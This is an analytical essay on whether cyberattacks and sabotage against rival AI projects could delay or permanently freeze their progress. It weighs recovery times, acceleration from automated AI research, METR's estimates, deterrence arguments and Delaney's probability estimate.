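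*Against racing to AGI* suggests that large projects could use so many AIs to fix bugs in their training software that the projects would become rather resistant even to the best-funded state hackers. A sabotaged project would need some working chips to run those AIs, but far fewer than it needs for training.

A defender can also make its machines harder to reach. Suppose a project is successfully attacked every ten days and takes ten days to recover each time, so it makes no progress. It then disconnects its cluster from outside networks, which slows its staff's work by a fifth but means the attacker needs 100 days for each success. The project now loses a tenth of its time to recovery and works at 80% speed for the rest, so it keeps 72% of its normal pace.

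Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but warns of a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. An attacker with better AI would have its best chance of freezing a rival's progress during that period. It would need 21 well-timed, successful attacks to keep a project that recovers from each one in ten days frozen throughout a seven-month lead.

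Faster patching helps much less if an attack breaks equipment, since AI cannot quickly produce a new power transformer. If each attack caused a six-month outage, two successful attacks six months apart would fit within a seven-month lead and stop the project for a year. Each attack would have to break equipment at nearly every site the project used, including any where it had rented machines after the first attack. Hackers would therefore have to come close to the continuous physical destruction modelled earlier, without using missiles.

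## When is a delay as good as a freeze for the attacker?

A delay can be as good as a freeze if the attacker uses the time to gain a lead that its rival can never overcome. This becomes more likely once AI does much of AI research, because the victim then loses more progress with each month of stoppage. Anthropic's models may already be improving twice as fast as they used to, largely thanks to AI, though evidence from other companies is less dramatic. Nobody knows how long a delay would have to be to give the attacker a permanent lead.

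### What a four-month halt costs

Suppose automated AI research triples a project's pace, so that each month brings as much progress as three months used to. If an attack then stops the project for four months, it loses:

4 months × 3 = 12 months of progress at the old rate

The attacker gains that whole year on its victim only if its own work continues undisturbed. In the table, two projects start level and both work at three times the old rate. Progress is measured in months of work at the old rate.

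| What happens to the attacker | Attacker's progress | Victim's progress | Attacker's lead after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries on undisturbed | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Retaliation halves its pace | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Retaliation stops it completely | 0 | 0 | None |

If both projects stop, both finish four months late and neither gains on the other, so the delay doesn't help an attacker that wants to win. It might suit a government that only wanted more time to make AI safe, or a third country with no AI project of its own.

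A follower that is about to automate its own research can gain a lot from briefly halting the leader. Suppose the leader already works at three times the old pace and is 12 months of progress ahead, while the follower works at the old pace and needs six more months to automate. Without sabotage, the lead grows by two months of progress every month and reaches 24 months by the time the follower automates. If the follower stops the leader for the first four months, the lead shrinks to 8 months and then grows back to 12. Once both work at the faster pace, the follower is four months of clock time behind instead of eight.

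Suppose the leader attacks the follower instead. A four-month halt at first sets the follower back by only four months of progress, because it is still working at the old pace. But the follower also starts automated research four months later, which eventually raises the loss to 12 months. An early attack can therefore set its victim back as far as a late one, but the victim has more time to make up the loss with new chips or borrowed methods before its research speeds up.

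### Could the victim ever catch up?

The case for a permanent loss comes from *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force that wants American AI companies to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states. She expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply near the "snowball point", when AI models do many of the critical parts of AI research. She warned that a leading project sabotaged at that moment "may have permanently lost". She said nobody knows how long the project would have to recover and still be competitive, but that it might be days, weeks or months.

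Compounding makes the worry plausible. Suppose each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, so that two equal projects each double their pace every four months. An attack stops one of them for the first four months.

| Months after the attack begins | Attacker's progress | Victim's progress | Gap in progress | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 | 4 months |
| 8 | 17.3 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 4 months |
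| 12 | 40.4 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 4 months |
| 16 | 86.6 | 40.4 | 46.2 | 4 months |

The gap in progress doubles every four months, but the victim still reaches each level of ability exactly four months after the attacker. A growing gap does not shut it out of the race. For that, the attacker has to do something with its lead, such as using its better AI to hack the victim again and again, or gaining such military superiority that it can order the victim to stop. A delay is therefore as good as a freeze when:

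attacker's lead before the attack + delay ≥ lead needed to stop the victim for good

An attacker that is two months behind has a lead of −2 months before the attack. If a one-month lead is enough to win the race, the attacker would need to cause a three-month delay.

Past attacks on companies suggest that an AI project would lose between ten days and two months if an attack stopped all its machines. If a lead of a few days were enough to win the race, almost any such attack on an equal rival would decide it. If the attacker needed a six-month lead, it would have to break power equipment at most of the rival's sites or keep repeating its attacks. Hackers probably couldn't gain a lead of several years, since even the modelled missile strikes on chips and factories caused delays of only one to five years.

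The required lead may be long. Delaney lists the argument that even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country can disconnect its nuclear control systems from outside networks, and an attempt to physically disable the weapons might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. AI progress could also slow as good ideas become harder to find, which would let the victim catch up before the attacker's lead became decisive.

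Whether a delay is as good as a freeze also depends on how long the speed-up lasts. Abecassis thinks automated research might lead to superintelligence too quickly for rivals to notice and respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. A two-week outage would use up half of a four-week race but only 2% of a two-year one.

Thiergart adds that covert sabotage could set a project back substantially even if its effect is small at first. A project moving at three times its earlier pace loses 3.6 months of progress, measured at the old pace, if silent corruption wastes a tenth of its work for a year. If the pace also compounds, the eventual gap is larger.

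### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

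These estimates are uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning about causes. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not be typical of research.

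The next table converts the main estimates into the cost of a four-month halt.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Progress lost, at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | No significant change | About 4 months |
| METR, with other companies' models | 1.4 times | 5.6 months |
| AI Futures Project, counting only the effect of AI | 1.7 times | 6.8 months |
| METR, main estimate for Anthropic | 2 times | 8 months |
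| METR, top of the range | 2.9 times | 11.6 months |

The tripled pace in the earlier example is therefore slightly above the highest of these estimates, and it illustrates what might happen after late 2026 more than late 2026 itself.

Google DeepMind found no clear acceleration even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or add to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But by the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was crediting much of the lab's recent gains to AI's own work on new models, The News International reported.

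Data on everyday work also suggest caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, measured by how long a person would need. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from test scores were 33 times the actual lengths at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. AI could still speed up research, because doing many short tasks could save researchers a great deal of time.

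Anthropic's acceleration also has a rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Nobody credited that jump to AI doing research. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, so it may simply have been slower to make the same change in training.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic would still lose about twice as much progress in each month of a halt as it once would have, because that loss depends only on its current pace. But there would be less reason to expect the pace to keep doubling, and in Thiergart's argument a short delay is so dangerous because progress compounds.

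### What the pretraining data add

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows an even sharper change. Cotra and Denain put its yearly fall at 0.022 until February 2026 and 0.156 since then, which gives their sevenfold acceleration. Pretraining loss measures only one phase of training, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI now makes seven times as much progress per month.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became much more capable. He reports a concern that the sudden change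 in the graph is a measurement error, which he doubts but cannot rule out.

The cause of the change also cannot be determined from the data. If OpenAI fixed old problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once, as gw suggests, the faster rate may not last. Sabotaging OpenAI during that burst would have delayed a large gain, but most of the ideas behind it would have survived.

### Losing the AI researchers

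Faster progress is only part of what AI adds to a project. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be multiplying Anthropic's research labour by much more than two, because labour is only one of the things that progress requires. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, then:

pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

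Doubling the overall pace through better methods alone would require methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because progress also depends on growth in training compute, which has not sped up. That would take four to nine times as much labour under the formula. Cotra raises her estimate for late 2026 to about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as a project uses up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. These figures are rough, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

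Relying on AI for research may create a new weakness. When AI did little of the research, staff could keep thinking and coding while the machines were down. If AI now provides nine tenths of the effective research labour, an outage also removes most of that labour.

Suppose an attack leaves the project with all its compute for experiments but makes its AI researchers unusable, perhaps because nobody trusts the current model, and this cuts labour to a tenth. The pace of improvement in methods would then fall to √(1/10), or about 32%, of its previous rate. Using an older, trusted model instead would reduce the loss.

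### A forecast for 2027

If the speed-up continues, a month could soon become more valuable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI.

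The group had not expected so much acceleration so soon. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

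METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the new forecast, so if METR has overestimated the effect of AI, the forecast is probably too early as well. The group's simple projections range from July 2027 to mid-2028, and some assume no further acceleration.

The forecast implies that a rival could lose far more progress to an attack late in 2027 than to the same attack in 2025. It also implies that an attacker that relies on the same kind of automated research has more to lose from retaliation.

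### Does the threat of a delay deter anyone?

An attacker might also hope that the threat of sabotage would stop a rival from racing at all, which is the aim of MAIM. Abecassis argues in an essay for MIRI that threatening a delay is too weak to do this. If a state believes that superintelligence brings permanent security and that losing the race means subjugation or destruction, it will accept a few months' delay and keep racing. A stronger threat would have to include attacks on things unrelated to AI, which would make war more likely.

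Suppose a government thinks it has a 50% chance of winning if nobody interferes and a 30% chance if rivals delay it through sabotage. If it stops while its rivals continue, it expects almost no chance. It will race, because the delay makes winning less likely without making stopping any better. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a similar objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that halting its own programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage.

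Abecassis also argues that deterrence might work because leaders often avoid risks. A high chance of losing an enormous investment could deter them even when the possible prize seems to justify the risk. But he thinks fear of a rival could just as easily push them to take it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if the rival keeps racing. The rival has to spend money and effort on defence that it could have spent on research. Increasingly severe attacks also show that the attacker is serious, and a rival that continues despite them reveals its intentions. Finally, countries are unlikely to sign an agreement they can't enforce, and the ability to sabotage a project gives them a way to enforce one.

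Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about cost is persuasive. If better security slows a project's work by a fifth, 24 months' work takes 30 months, so the project loses six months even without another attack. Their argument about signalling is weaker for hacking than for open attacks. They say deterrence works even if the victim can't tell who attacked it, and a victim may fear more sabotage without knowing who is responsible. But an anonymous attack reveals little about any particular state's resolve, and silent corruption can't signal anything until the victim finds it.

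An agreement to stop would change the government's choice in the example. If each side could check that the other had stopped, stopping would no longer mean defeat, and the threat of a delay might be enough to keep both sides from breaking the agreement. Sabotage would then only need to slow a violator until other countries could respond.

### Delaney's 25%

Delaney's estimate that these dynamics have about a 25% chance of slowing AI by at least six months comes from multiplying three judgements.

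| Condition | His probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The first two conditions already include a six-month delay, and the probability that both hold is 42%. Requiring the United States to back down as well lowers the probability to 25%, which is closer to the chance that both countries end up restraining themselves. For an attacker that wants only a delay, 42% is the more relevant number.

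Both numbers cover more than hacking. Delaney's list of possible attacks also includes missile strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, so the chance that hackers alone could cause a six-month delay must be lower. He also notes that the conditions affect one another, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate fiercely. The probabilities are his personal judgements, and small changes to them greatly change the result. At 50% for each condition, the product would be 12.5%.

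### Is time bought by attack worth having?

A six-month delay is less useful to the attacker if it stirs up war fever than if the two sides use it to negotiate. A government that has just suffered a serious attack is likely to hide its AI projects, move them to hardened sites and take control of the AI companies. It may also put more effort into military AI and less into safety. The attacker would then face a more hostile rival and know less about what that rival was building.

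Suppose a country expects to reach superintelligence in 24 months and devotes 20% of its research to making AI safe. That amounts to 4.8 months of full-time safety work. If an attack adds six months but leads the government to cut the share to 10%, the country does only 3 months of full-time safety work over the 30 months. It would have to keep the share at 16% or more to do as much safety work as before. Such a cut makes a delay much less attractive to an attacker whose aim is safety, but it matters less to one that only wants to overtake.

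Nationalisation can also shorten the delay by letting the government pool companies' compute, but secrecy and strict security can lengthen it. Thiergart thinks that dividing information between separate teams, as secret American government programmes do, would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount.

Sabotage could also destroy the trust that a voluntary slowdown needs. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining data as part of a proposal for common limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its AI. Pachocki decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify informing competitors. A company that expected its competitors' governments to use such figures to time an attack would have good reason to stop publishing them.

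Voluntary delays also have problems. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that if pretraining were limited, companies might rely more on reinforcement learning or use the time to find better training methods. But they could at least talk to one another, and they wouldn't have to repair their machines at the same time.

The prospect of further attacks creates a dilemma over how strong defences against hacking should be. Delaney suggests that people who want deterrence to work might oppose the strongest defences, because a rival that can still use cyberattacks has less reason to use missiles. Thiergart's task force wants American companies to have those defences. If they work, hackers will find it harder to cause delays, and a rival that still believes it needs a delay will have to choose between accepting defeat and attacking more openly.
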